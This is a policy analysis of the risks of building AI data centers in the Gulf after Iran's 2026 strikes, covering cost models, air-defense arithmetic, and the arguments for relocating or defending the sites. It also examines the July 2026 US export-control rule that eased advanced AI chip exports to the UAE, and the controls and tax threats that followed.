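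The war's effect on the UAE's power costs is harder to judge. The closure of Hormuz and strikes on Qatar's gas plants pushed European gas prices to a four-year high, according to CSIS, but an Emirati data center buys power from a state that produces its own oil and gas and can hold down the price. Physical damage to power plants is a greater danger than expensive fuel. *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*, a March CNN report by Liu and Eadicicco, identifies desalination plants as another weak point, because data centers need water for cooling.

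### What would put the UAE back in front

After a short war, the UAE's 1.7 percent cost disadvantage would amount to about $170 million on the 100-megawatt site. A three-month delay costs an American site $178 million, so the two countries would be about even if American projects slipped by just another three months. After a prolonged war, American projects would have to slip by more than a year to offset the UAE's disadvantage.

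A three-month delay is well within the range of what American projects now face. The turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028, and large turbines can take two or three years or more to arrive. Developers who cannot get turbines must wait for a grid connection, which takes a year longer by the paper's estimate. Local opposition to data centers is also growing.

Differences in revenue could also reverse the ranking. The paper's model treats a chip as earning the same everywhere, although the paper found that cloud prices varied within a 10 percent band across most of the countries. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so an extra 1 percent in revenue would make up for a short war. If customers demand a discount for the risk of an outage, the site's value would fall instead.

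The Emirati government could pay the difference. Costs rise roughly in proportion to size, so closing the short-war gap for a full gigawatt would take about $1.7 billion, a small sum next to the $1.4 trillion the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States. GovAI found no clear cost advantage in the UAE, and had already suggested subsidies as one possible reason for American companies' interest. Abu Dhabi could also promise to cover war damage, but a long conflict would cut the oil income it would need to pay. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged war could shrink the UAE's economy by about 5 percent.

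Gulf investors may also accept lower returns. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, a 2025 analysis in a chip industry newsletter, credited them with a "huge advantage in cost of capital" over American hyperscalers. The model doesn't include such an investor, but Stargate UAE has one, G42. An American company renting computing power there would care more about the rent than the construction cost, and G42 could keep the rent low by accepting a smaller profit.

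## Leave the Gulf or defend it: the argument after the strikes

An owner who can wait years for a return can absorb the cost of delay and insurance. The United States also has to consider what it would lose if Iran disabled the data centers during a crisis, a loss that does not appear in any owner's accounts. After March 2026, some analysts concluded that the most important data centers belong elsewhere, while others wanted the Gulf states to keep building them and defend them. The strikes also raised questions about whether American forces would have to protect the sites and whether the Gulf states' alignment with Washington had made the sites targets.

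### How far the case for leaving extends

Sam Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expected such attacks to become more common as AI grew in importance (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). His case against the Gulf depends on three premises: large data centers are easy to find and disable, Iran has the means and the motive to attack them, and American companies can build elsewhere. If all three are true, the United States should not put computing there that it cannot do without.

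The March strikes are good evidence that Iran can hit data centers in the Gulf. Ukraine's drone attack in October on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, was a better test of how vulnerable AI clusters are. It disabled three data centers that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, reported that Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Martin added that no cloud company in the Gulf, including Amazon, could reasonably promise customers that the disruption there would not recur.

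The essay *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf* (Bartnick, 2026) went further and was presented as explaining why the build-out was "doomed from the start". That phrase is too strong, because the project's first 200 megawatts were still on schedule in September.

Drone range alone is a poor rule for choosing sites. Winter-Levy expected attacks beyond the Middle East. In 2025 he and Alasdair Phillips-Robins suggested Finland, which has a long border with Russia, as one alternative to the Gulf. The model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026 also includes South Korea, which is within reach of North Korean artillery. Nobody had attacked data centers in either country, but an attack is possible in both, so the argument for preferring them has to be that one is less likely there than in the Gulf.

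The argument also does not cover every data center. Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis wrote in 2025 about "critical" sites, and Winter-Levy had accepted that year that the risk of exporting tens of thousands of chips to the Gulf was manageable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper funded by Google's charitable arm, makes the distinction explicit by examining "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions". Its main concern is sites used for frontier model development, which includes the inference that developers run for their own research.

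Serving a finished model to customers in Dubai or Nairobi is less sensitive than training one, because a developer with spare capacity can redirect their requests if the site fails. But a site used only for inference still holds a copy of the model's weights, which a spy could steal. A rule allowing only inference would also be hard to enforce, since an operator can switch a large cluster of GB300s to training without anyone outside noticing. A limit on cluster size would be easier to check.

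### The case for building and defending

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, is the most prominent defender of continuing to build data centers in the Gulf. In May, Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the strikes had left the region's advantages in capital, energy and geography intact.

Soliman wrote that no other class of investor was spending $30 billion to $50 billion on a single gigawatt. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Brookings noted that Gulf money matters more to AI developers that depend on outside investors. Soliman also called the Gulf's energy the cheapest in the world, but conceded that Iranian strikes on Gulf power plants could undermine this advantage. GovAI had estimated that American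 data centers paid less for energy.

His geographical argument is about latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Saving about an eighth of a second helps with live speech but makes little difference for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. A data center in India would be closer still to Indian users. The Gulf does have an advantage in serving East Africa and parts of the Middle East, but only for inference (running trained models).

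Soliman wrote about the subject again in Foreign Policy on July 16, in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*. He said those who wanted to move AI work out of the region believed that the Gulf is too unstable for critical infrastructure and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. He rejected the second belief outright, but Winter-Levy's case does not depend on it. Even if the Gulf states know how to build under threat, a company that can build somewhere safer still needs a reason to take the risk.

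Soliman had written in May that much would depend on when the war ended and whether Washington and Tehran reached a lasting agreement. But American airstrikes resumed on July 8, eight days before the second article appeared, and Trump declared the June agreement "over", according to New Lines Magazine's *The Paths Forward for the Gulf States and Iran*.

### Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan

Soliman argued in July that the Gulf should copy how Ukraine responded to Russian threats against its digital infrastructure. In May he had pointed to Ukraine's arms industry, which attracted foreign companies while Russia was bombing the country.

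Ukraine is a good precedent for keeping services running, but one of its most important steps was to move data out of the country. In 2022 it changed its law to allow government records on cloud servers abroad. A Gulf state that did the same would be doing part of what advocates of relocation want. Ukraine's arms makers are a weaker comparison. They supply an army fighting for the country's survival, and foreign firms go to Ukraine partly to test weapons in combat. An American AI developer would learn nothing comparable from having its chips in a war zone.

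Soliman's other examples are South Korea, which began a state-led industrial push after President Richard Nixon signaled a partial withdrawal of American troops in 1969, and Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion. Both show that a government can keep investing for decades beside a hostile neighbor. But Iran has already hit data centers in the Gulf, while North Korea was not bombing South Korea's new factories and China has never attacked Taiwan's chip plants. The examples also explain why Gulf governments would keep investing better than why their American partners would. South Korea and Taiwan had nowhere else to build a national industry, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI can choose among many countries.

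Taiwan is both a model and a warning for Washington. In 2025, critics cited American dependence on Taiwanese chips as a mistake not to repeat. Brookings made a similar comparison, but thought AI data centers were unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking.

### What better defenses could do

Soliman's best evidence is how well the Gulf's air defenses performed. By May 6, according to his figures, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles during the war, and 253 of the drones and 150 of the missiles had hit. About 95 percent failed to get through, and he concluded that defending AI data centers was "eminently feasible".

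Data centers remain vulnerable even when defenses intercept most incoming weapons. Just over 400 weapons still landed, and damage to a handful of Amazon buildings disabled two cloud regions. At a 95 percent interception rate, an attack by 20 drones has about a 64 percent chance of at least one hit. To bring that chance below 10 percent, defenders would have to stop about 99.5 percent of the drones.

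A second layer of defense could close much of that gap. Soliman described two approaches, which a government could combine. It could rely on the national air defenses that protect cities and bases, or give each cluster of data centers its own. Suppose the national system stops 95 percent of drones, and weapons at the campus stop 90 percent of the rest. Only one drone in 200 would then reach its target, and the chance of a hit from an attack by 20 would fall to just under 10 percent. This assumes the layers fail independently, which is optimistic if one radar network guides both. Still, the calculation supports his view that dedicated defenses are worth considering for the largest sites. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that doubling down on the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers", Kahn reported.

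Brookings was more doubtful. It considered reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defense costly and possibly unreliable against a sustained campaign of cheap drones. Defenses around a campus don't protect undersea cables either. In May 2026, media linked to the IRGC demanded that foreign cable operators obtain Iranian permits, pay tolls and give repair work to Iranian companies, according to the Hoover Institution. Iran may be unable to enforce this, but it could threaten repair ships and delay their work.

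Soliman also wanted planners to spread capacity over several sites instead of concentrating gigawatts in one place. Dispersal would work well for inference but not for large training runs, so it would remove much of the reason for building a 5-gigawatt campus.

Several analysts compared data centers with the oil and water plants that Gulf states already defend. Marks wrote that computing infrastructure was no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than a refinery or a desalination plant, and Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO told DW that data centers needed similar protection. The comparison is sound for planning defenses but does not help in choosing a location. Saudi Arabia has to process oil near its fields and desalinate water near its cities, but much of the computing planned for Abu Dhabi could run on another continent.

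### Who would defend the data centers

Yasir Atalan expected the Gulf's AI projects to continue on different terms. "Protection is becoming inseparable from access," he wrote in *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), an April essay in Foreign Policy. He predicted that future deals would combine chips with security guarantees, defense cooperation and tighter political conditions. Each side has a reason to negotiate chips and air defense together, because Washington is a main supplier of both. Gulf governments need American chips, and the chips are of little use if customers think Iran can disable them at will.

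Brookings warned that if expensive computing clusters became concentrated abroad, Washington might have to make additional security commitments to defend them. Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin of CSIS argued that oil reserves had made the Gulf central to American foreign policy and that computing could raise its importance again.

Several things could limit such an obligation. American troops are already stationed near the Abu Dhabi campus, so the United States would bear part of the cost of protecting it anyway. The UAE could also buy and operate more defenses of its own. Soliman proposed an arrangement, either with Washington or collectively among the Gulf states, that would give computing the same priority as energy facilities. Selling weapons is a much smaller commitment than promising to fight, though in a long war Gulf buyers would still compete with American forces for scarce interceptors.

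A formal guarantee would create problems beyond the cost of the interceptors. It would encourage companies to build in exposed places, since taxpayers would bear part of the risk while the owners kept the profits. It would also let Iran draw the United States into a confrontation by attacking a commercial building. A guarantee might deter such an attack, but American bases in the UAE and Bahrain did not deter the March attacks.

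Gulf governments have reason to want firmer protection than they had. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in 2024, American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped to intercept them. That left Gulf governments wondering what would happen if Iran attacked them instead, according to *The End of the Axis of Abraham*, a May 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs.

Protection could also give Washington back some of the leverage it loses once the chips are delivered. A host government keeps the chips it has received, but it needs interceptors, radar data and repairs for as long as the threat lasts. This leverage would be limited, because withdrawing protection from Stargate UAE would endanger the business of OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies.

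Events have not yet properly tested the forecast in Atalan's essay. The Commerce Department approved G42's first chips before the war, so their arrival in May 2026 is weak evidence about the terms of later deals. In a later article, Atalan put more weight on what the Gulf states could do themselves. He proposed that they treat AI campuses, cable landing stations and their power systems as one class of critical infrastructure, and hold backup capacity for one another. A backup in a neighboring country would help after an isolated attack but might fail in a regional war, as Amazon's Bahrain region did. He also suggested backups in the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and Europe, which would deal with that problem better.

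### Whether alignment drew the attacks

Joseph Farsakh, a senior associate at CSIS, reported that advisers in Gulf governments were asking whether alignment with Washington had made them safer or "paint[ed] a target" on their infrastructure. He thought the UAE had taken the greatest risk by normalizing relations with Israel and cooperating with its security services. In his account, Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely because they had kept more distance.

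His own figures complicate this. Iranian strikes stopped Qatar's production of liquefied natural gas, and he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged war would shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14 percent each, and the UAE's by about 5 percent. This shows that keeping some distance from Israel was poor protection against the war, but not that Iran preferred to attack Qatar, since much of the difference comes from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

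Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*, published in May 2026, blames American technology policy more directly. It argues that Washington made access to its chips conditional on removing Chinese equipment, then used the resulting infrastructure for military operations. It calls the conditions a "loyalty test" and notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's target list.

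Farsakh and Responsible Statecraft both state as fact that the cloud infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the American military, but neither shows that it was. Responsible Statecraft relies on reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify targets, and that Claude runs on AWS. But AWS has data centers in many countries, so the military's use of Claude need not have involved those in Bahrain or the UAE. Kahn, who also described the military's use of Claude, wrote that nobody knew whether the strikes had affected American military computing. The contractor who spoke to DefenseScoop said that sensitive military work stayed in the United States. Farsakh's essay and the one in Responsible Statecraft are worded so similarly that they should not count as independent evidence. Responsible Statecraft also puts the March 1 strikes before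 dawn, although AWS's records point to the afternoon.

A more modest version of the argument holds up well. Iran threatened regional companies with American shareholders regardless of what their computers were used for, so American ownership was enough to make a data center a target. Responsible Statecraft adds that Iran did not attack Chinese data centers in the Gulf. A campus built with Huawei chips might therefore have been safer from deliberate attack, but the host country would not have been, because Iran also hit hotels, ports and gas plants and had reasons to attack states with American bases regardless of whose chips they bought.

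Responsible Statecraft recommends that the United States tell and consult a partner country before using commercial data centers there for military operations. This recommendation does not depend on the disputed claim. Separating military from commercial work would also help. Defense.info describes mixing them in one facility as a liability, because a site that contributes meaningfully to military activity may lose its legal protection as a civilian object.

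So far, the UAE has not adopted Farsakh's view that Gulf states should seek more autonomy. Soliman quotes its ambassador in Washington as saying in May, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying." Ambassadors rarely say in public that their government is reconsidering its policy, but Farsakh also doubted that any change in foreign policy would redirect the Gulf's technology investments.

### Attack, sabotage and power shortages elsewhere

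Moving computing out of the Gulf would not make it safe. An expert interviewed by The National (2026) said that Middle Eastern data centers were not uniquely vulnerable and that even the United States had few good ways to defend private infrastructure against drones and missiles. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reported that American sites were open to physical attack and hacking, and that the Pentagon had little spare capacity to replace what it lost. Defense.info noted that data centers were clustered a few miles from the Pentagon. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, an AI policy research institute, describes Western AI data centers as tempting targets for Chinese and Russian sabotage.

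These are reasons to protect data centers everywhere, but some locations are still more dangerous than others. No country has struck a data center in the United States with drones or missiles, while Iran has damaged several in the Gulf and threatened more. Hackers and saboteurs can operate in both places, so moving a data center from the Gulf to Texas removes the most likely kind of physical attack without necessarily adding a new one. In a war with China or Russia, however, sites on American soil could become targets. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025, which is a reason to keep some of it abroad, but not to choose a country already under attack.

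Power shortages are a stronger objection to relocation. In AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, Jesse Marks cited an International Energy Agency estimate that a lack of grid capacity could delay about a fifth of planned data centers worldwide. The United States imported 71 percent of the large power transformers it needed in 2023, and new restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting a data center to the grid can take up to seven years in northern Virginia. Marks also cited a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. If companies cannot build at home, refusing to build in the Gulf might reduce the computing available to the United States rather than move it somewhere safer.

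An owner can roughly compare the risk of delay in the United States with the risk of attack in the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million. Suppose that a similar Gulf site avoids the delay but could suffer an attack costing $3 billion, about as much as the site cost to build. The Gulf site is then the better choice only if the chance of such an attack is below about 18 percent over twelve years, or less than 2 percent a year. In 2026 the war damaged at least four of the region's roughly 233 data centers, also just under 2 percent, and few owners can have lost $3 billion. An ordinary Gulf site might therefore still be the better choice, especially if fighting is rare. A campus that Iran has threatened by name probably faces a higher risk.

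An attack would also probably come at a worse time for the United States than a delay. Companies can foresee a shortage of transformers and plan around it, but an attack on Gulf data centers would most likely happen during a war, when the military and the economy might need the computing most and replacement chips would be hardest to get.

### How much risk is acceptable

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Nobody outside the governments involved knows how well defenses at a single campus would stop a concentrated drone attack, or whether any American military work ran in the damaged Amazon buildings. Forecasts of how long data centers in the United States will wait for power also vary widely, and the case for building abroad weakens if the wait is short.

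Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds of further attacks. A Gulf government that wants a national AI industry has to build it at home, so it may reasonably accept a risk that an American company would refuse. "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades," the head of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund said after the strikes, according to MEPEI, a research institute. Soliman acknowledged that American hyperscalers have less patient shareholders, though Gulf financing reduces what the companies stand to lose.

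The two camps are closest on small and medium-sized sites. Winter-Levy objects to putting critical computing in the Gulf, and Soliman thought a 50-megawatt data center serving local businesses might not need the same protection as a 5-gigawatt cluster. Both regard the largest campuses as strategic, but Soliman would therefore defend them like energy facilities, while Winter-Levy would build them elsewhere. By September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus after rethinking "how and where critical infrastructure should be built", according to Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026), in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

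## The US government's response and the July 2026 export rule

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it much easier to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. The change came four months after the first strikes on Amazon and two days after American airstrikes on Iran resumed, and it rewarded the UAE for its help in the war. It did not require data centers to be protected from attack, and it removed some of the controls that Washington had used to keep the chips from China. In November the administration partly restored those controls, and Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

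### Witkoff's "risk premium"

Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy for the Middle East, acknowledged the danger to data centers within a month of the first strikes. He spoke on March 27 at a Miami Beach summit of the Future Investment Initiative, a Saudi-backed institute, according to a photo caption in the Miami Herald (2026). Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, wrote in a Semafor column that Witkoff had warned of a "risk premium" in the region because infrastructure such as data centers might be "blown up". Latitude Media, an energy news site, quoted the same words.

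A risk premium is the extra return investors want for putting money somewhere dangerous. The term accounts for the risk to a data center's owner, who can accept the danger if the profit is high enough, but not for the possible loss to the United States in a crisis. Witkoff accepted that Iran could destroy data centers in the Gulf, but neither account of his remarks mentions a plan to protect them or a proposal to build elsewhere.

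Trump had already signed an executive order in July 2025 that declared data centers in the United States critical national security infrastructure and directed federal agencies to speed up their permits. Latitude Media pointed out that the order does not cover Abu Dhabi. Faster permits would have done little to protect data centers there from drones.

On the day Witkoff spoke, The National's *Trump urges Saudi Arabia to join Abraham Accords* (2026) quoted an analyst named Alexander, who thought the war might help the Gulf states get chips sooner. He agreed that a cheap drone could disable an expensive data center. But he expected the war to give the Gulf "a strong case" for closer ties with Washington and a larger supply of chips, and this proved correct for the UAE within four months.

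### What the July rule changed

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that determine which exports need a license. The UAE was in two of the groups for countries that raise particular concerns, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology). The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removed the UAE from both and added it to A:5, which includes many of the closest US allies.

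Exports to countries in A:5 can qualify for an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters ship many sensitive goods without applying for a license, as long as they keep records and meet other conditions. The goods include some military equipment, commercial satellites, and civilian technology with military uses, such as certain equipment for nuclear power. In the UAE, only recipients that BIS has approved can receive goods under the exemption.

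After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, BIS enforced its AI chip license requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Taking the UAE out of D:4 would have ended the requirement for almost every buyer there. BIS therefore added a separate provision that kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted sales in which the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list.

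| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
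| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy help review ordinary license applications, but the rule gives them no stated role in these decisions.

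The rule does not limit how many chips an approved company can import. It also does not divide them between G42 and American companies, as the draft agreement of May 2025 would have done. The change immediately affected Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts would hold at least twice as many chips as Commerce had approved for G42. Under the old system, G42 or its American partners would have needed more licenses to fill the site, but after July 10 they could fill it without them.

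BIS expected the change to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

### The official reasons

In its press release announcing the change, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the UAE with supporting American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury". It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in September 2024. The UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data centers at home with investment in American ones.

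The rule also says that the UAE "played a key role" in the campaign but does not describe that role. It values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, though Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) more accurately describes a sum of that size as a pledge.

Sheikh Tahnoun and other Emirati officials, who had lobbied for chips for years, used the war to press their request. They approached the White House directly after the campaign began, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which won easier access to American technology after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. The precedent is imperfect because India had joined three of the four international groups that coordinate export controls by the time Washington moved it to A:5 in 2018, while the UAE belongs to none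 of them.

Just Security wrote that the administration probably wanted both to restart stalled investments and to reward a vocal supporter of the war. Both motives fit the official documents, which describe Iran as a common enemy and do not discuss its attacks on data centers. Although the war had made the Emirati campus more dangerous to build, it had also strengthened the UAE's claim to American chips.

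### Protection from attack

The rule does not require an approved company to defend its buildings against drones, spread its chips over several sites, or keep copies of its data outside the Gulf. The US government could have made some of these steps a condition of approval. Keeping copies outside the Gulf would have cost little compared with air defense, and might have been worthwhile given Amazon's loss of customer data in Bahrain.

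The rule may still help the UAE defend itself. Its armed forces can now receive some military goods without a license. American companies and individuals can more easily service, finance and ship goods for Emirati missile and drone projects, according to the law firm Steptoe. This could help the UAE develop cheap drones that intercept other drones, although neither the rule nor the press release mentions that use. BIS described the rule's purpose in more general terms: equipping the Emirati military to support American interests in the region.

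The provision most relevant to physical security lets the eight American companies use STA to import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centers. These cameras can help guards find intruders at night and might help them spot low-flying drones, but they cannot stop a drone. G42 and Core42 do not have STA approval, so the company building the campus would have to get the same equipment another way.

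The rule also leaves out the most important air defense weapons, Patriot and THAAD interceptors. The State Department regulates these separately and had not published a similar exemption for the UAE when Steptoe reviewed the change. Emirati access to them still depends on individual arms sales and on how many interceptors the United States can spare.

Just Security objected that the rule would encourage companies to build critical infrastructure "within easy range of drone and missile strikes". A defender of the rule could reply that it only permits companies to import chips. They still have to decide whether a site is worth the risk, and the war had given them reasons to hesitate. Amazon, for instance, gained the right to bring chips into the UAE without a license while its cloud region there was out of service for reasons unrelated to licensing.

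For other companies, however, licensing had been a serious obstacle, as G42's long wait for its first chips showed. If a building is finished and lacks only chips, ending the licensing delay could make up for much of the time lost to the war. The objection has some force because the rule makes building in the Gulf more attractive, even though it doesn't force anyone to build there.

### Warnings about China

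Most of the political opposition concerned diversion. In an August 5 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Politico report that Commerce staff had warned the technology could reach China. Politico also reported that the administration overruled career staff who had recommended against moving the UAE to A:5. Warren asked Lutnick for any security analysis the department had done. Without those documents, it is hard to judge how strong the staff's evidence was or whether anyone answered it.

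She also pointed out in her letter that the UAE had not joined any of the four groups that coordinate controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional military technology. She said that every other country in A:5 belonged to at least one. The rule's table lists the UAE in A:5 but in none of the four columns for those groups, which supports her point about the UAE. Members commit to common lists of controlled goods, which matters in this case because the UAE has long been a hub for shipping restricted technology onward.

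BIS answered the general concern by describing the UAE in the rule as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. American export control officers work there with the local authorities. In the same passage, BIS acknowledged that smugglers might try to exploit the country's ports and its new status. A good national system could reduce that danger even without membership in the international groups, but BIS published no evidence of how often Emirati authorities catch diverted chips.

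Some critics doubted that the UAE's help in the war was relevant. Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner on Iran did not show the UAE could "keep a data center secure". This is a fair criticism of the official reasoning, because military cooperation may justify a reward but is weak evidence that G42 can keep out Chinese customers or protect a model's weights from theft.

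### How much oversight remains

A Just Security article argued that the administration had abandoned most of its oversight of G42. The November 2025 approvals carried security and reporting requirements that license-free shipments do not. The article concluded that limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers had disappeared along with the licenses, and that Washington would be less able to protect model weights from theft.

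Under the rule, an approved company is still subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which can require a license based on how a product will be used or who will use it. These restrictions cover, for example, work on weapons of mass destruction and companies on the American trade blacklist.

When a company applies for a license, officials can check the buyer and set terms in advance, but under part 744 the exporter generally has to recognize a prohibited use itself, and BIS may learn of a violation only after the chips have arrived. In July, these controls would probably not have stopped an ordinary Chinese technology company from renting a cluster in Abu Dhabi to train a commercial model, so Just Security was right that a gap had opened.

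The administration narrowed the gap four months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on renting computing power abroad. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

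The rule's main provision requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed places, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based there. The requirement probably applies to G42 and the eight American companies, because it is an end-use control under part 744 and the July approvals do not override those controls.

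If so, the November rule restored the most important limit that Just Security thought had been lost. It does not restore every condition a license could impose, such as usage logs or inspections. Its effect will depend on how BIS defines "significant" use and whether data center operators can identify a customer's real owner, which may be hard when a Chinese developer rents through a company in a third country.

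Sources differ on when operators must comply. Morrison Foerster reported that the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The law firm is the stronger source, though the two reports could refer to different parts of the rule.

In her August letter, Warren asked Lutnick seven questions about diversion, the missing security analysis, the role of other departments, and whether more countries would receive the same status. None concerned an attack on a data center, although Iran had damaged several by then. Senators had not asked about such an attack in their 2025 letters either.

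### Sheikh Tahnoun's investment in the Trump family's company

Warren also raised the possibility that the president's business interests had influenced the decision. Emirati companies tied to Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial and taken seats on its board. The Trump and Witkoff families founded World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said the arrangement "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", according to The Jerusalem Post. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

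The investment came in 2025, and Sheikh Tahnoun then reportedly sought chip approvals in meetings with American officials. Commerce approved G42's first chips that November and lifted the license requirement in July 2026. This sequence gives critics reason to ask questions, but it does not show that the investment caused either decision. The UAE had wanted the chips for years, the Biden administration had already deepened the military relationship, and the war gave Trump another reason to help.

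The report that officials overruled their own staff makes the matter harder to dismiss. The official explanation would be more convincing if internal records showed that senior officials had considered the staff's warnings and answered them. Records with no such answer would leave the decision poorly explained, though they would not prove a bribe.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

No other country in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, received the UAE's new status, according to Semafor. The July rule concerns only the UAE and does not explain why BIS left its neighbors out, so the reasons have to be inferred from what BIS praised in the UAE.

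Several of those points do not apply to Saudi Arabia in the same way. The UAE was already a Major Defense Partner, had an AI framework six months before Saudi Arabia did, and had promised matching data centers in the United States. Support for the war is a less certain explanation. In March, the Miami Herald cited a New York Times report that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was urging Trump to keep fighting. If so, Saudi Arabia encouraged the war privately but did not get the same treatment as the UAE, which supported it more publicly.

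Humain still needs a license whenever it buys advanced American chips, and its November 2025 approval covers only a small part of what it plans to install.

The requirement also affects American companies that want to build in Saudi Arabia. Amazon and xAI can import chips into the UAE without a license, but AWS would still need licenses for its Riyadh AI Zone, as would xAI for its Saudi data centers with Humain. Neither company could avoid the requirement by importing chips into Abu Dhabi and then shipping them to Saudi Arabia, because the second shipment would need its own authorization.

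The November rule kept this difference. It restored license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia, and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Morrison Foerster reported an exclusion for qualifying American companies in those five countries. An American company may therefore find it easier to bring chips into Malaysia than into Saudi Arabia.

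Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favoring the UAE for long and expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar terms. If they succeed, Washington will have fewer licenses it can use to influence how the region uses its chips. For now, the UAE's better terms draw investment there. That may expose more of it to attack if Joseph Farsakh of CSIS is right that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia less fiercely than the UAE during the war.

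### The tax threat and the midterms

On November 20, four months after making chip exports to the UAE easier, Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He objected to a planned data center in Finland. His reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", so the threat was not a response to Iran's attacks.

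Daly and Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, that Trump gave no details and admitted he had not yet told his own officials. He did not mention an exemption for the Gulf in the published accounts of his remarks. A broad tax would discourage the eight American companies from using the access that BIS had given them in July, and from building in Finland, which critics of the Gulf projects had suggested as a safer alternative.

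A fairly small tax could change where a company builds. In the Carnegie model, a tax of more than about $350 million on a 100-megawatt site would have erased even the UAE's prewar advantage.

The effect on Stargate UAE would depend on how officials wrote the policy. A tax on building data centers might not apply to the project, because G42 is building and paying for the site, but a tax on American companies that rent computing power abroad would.

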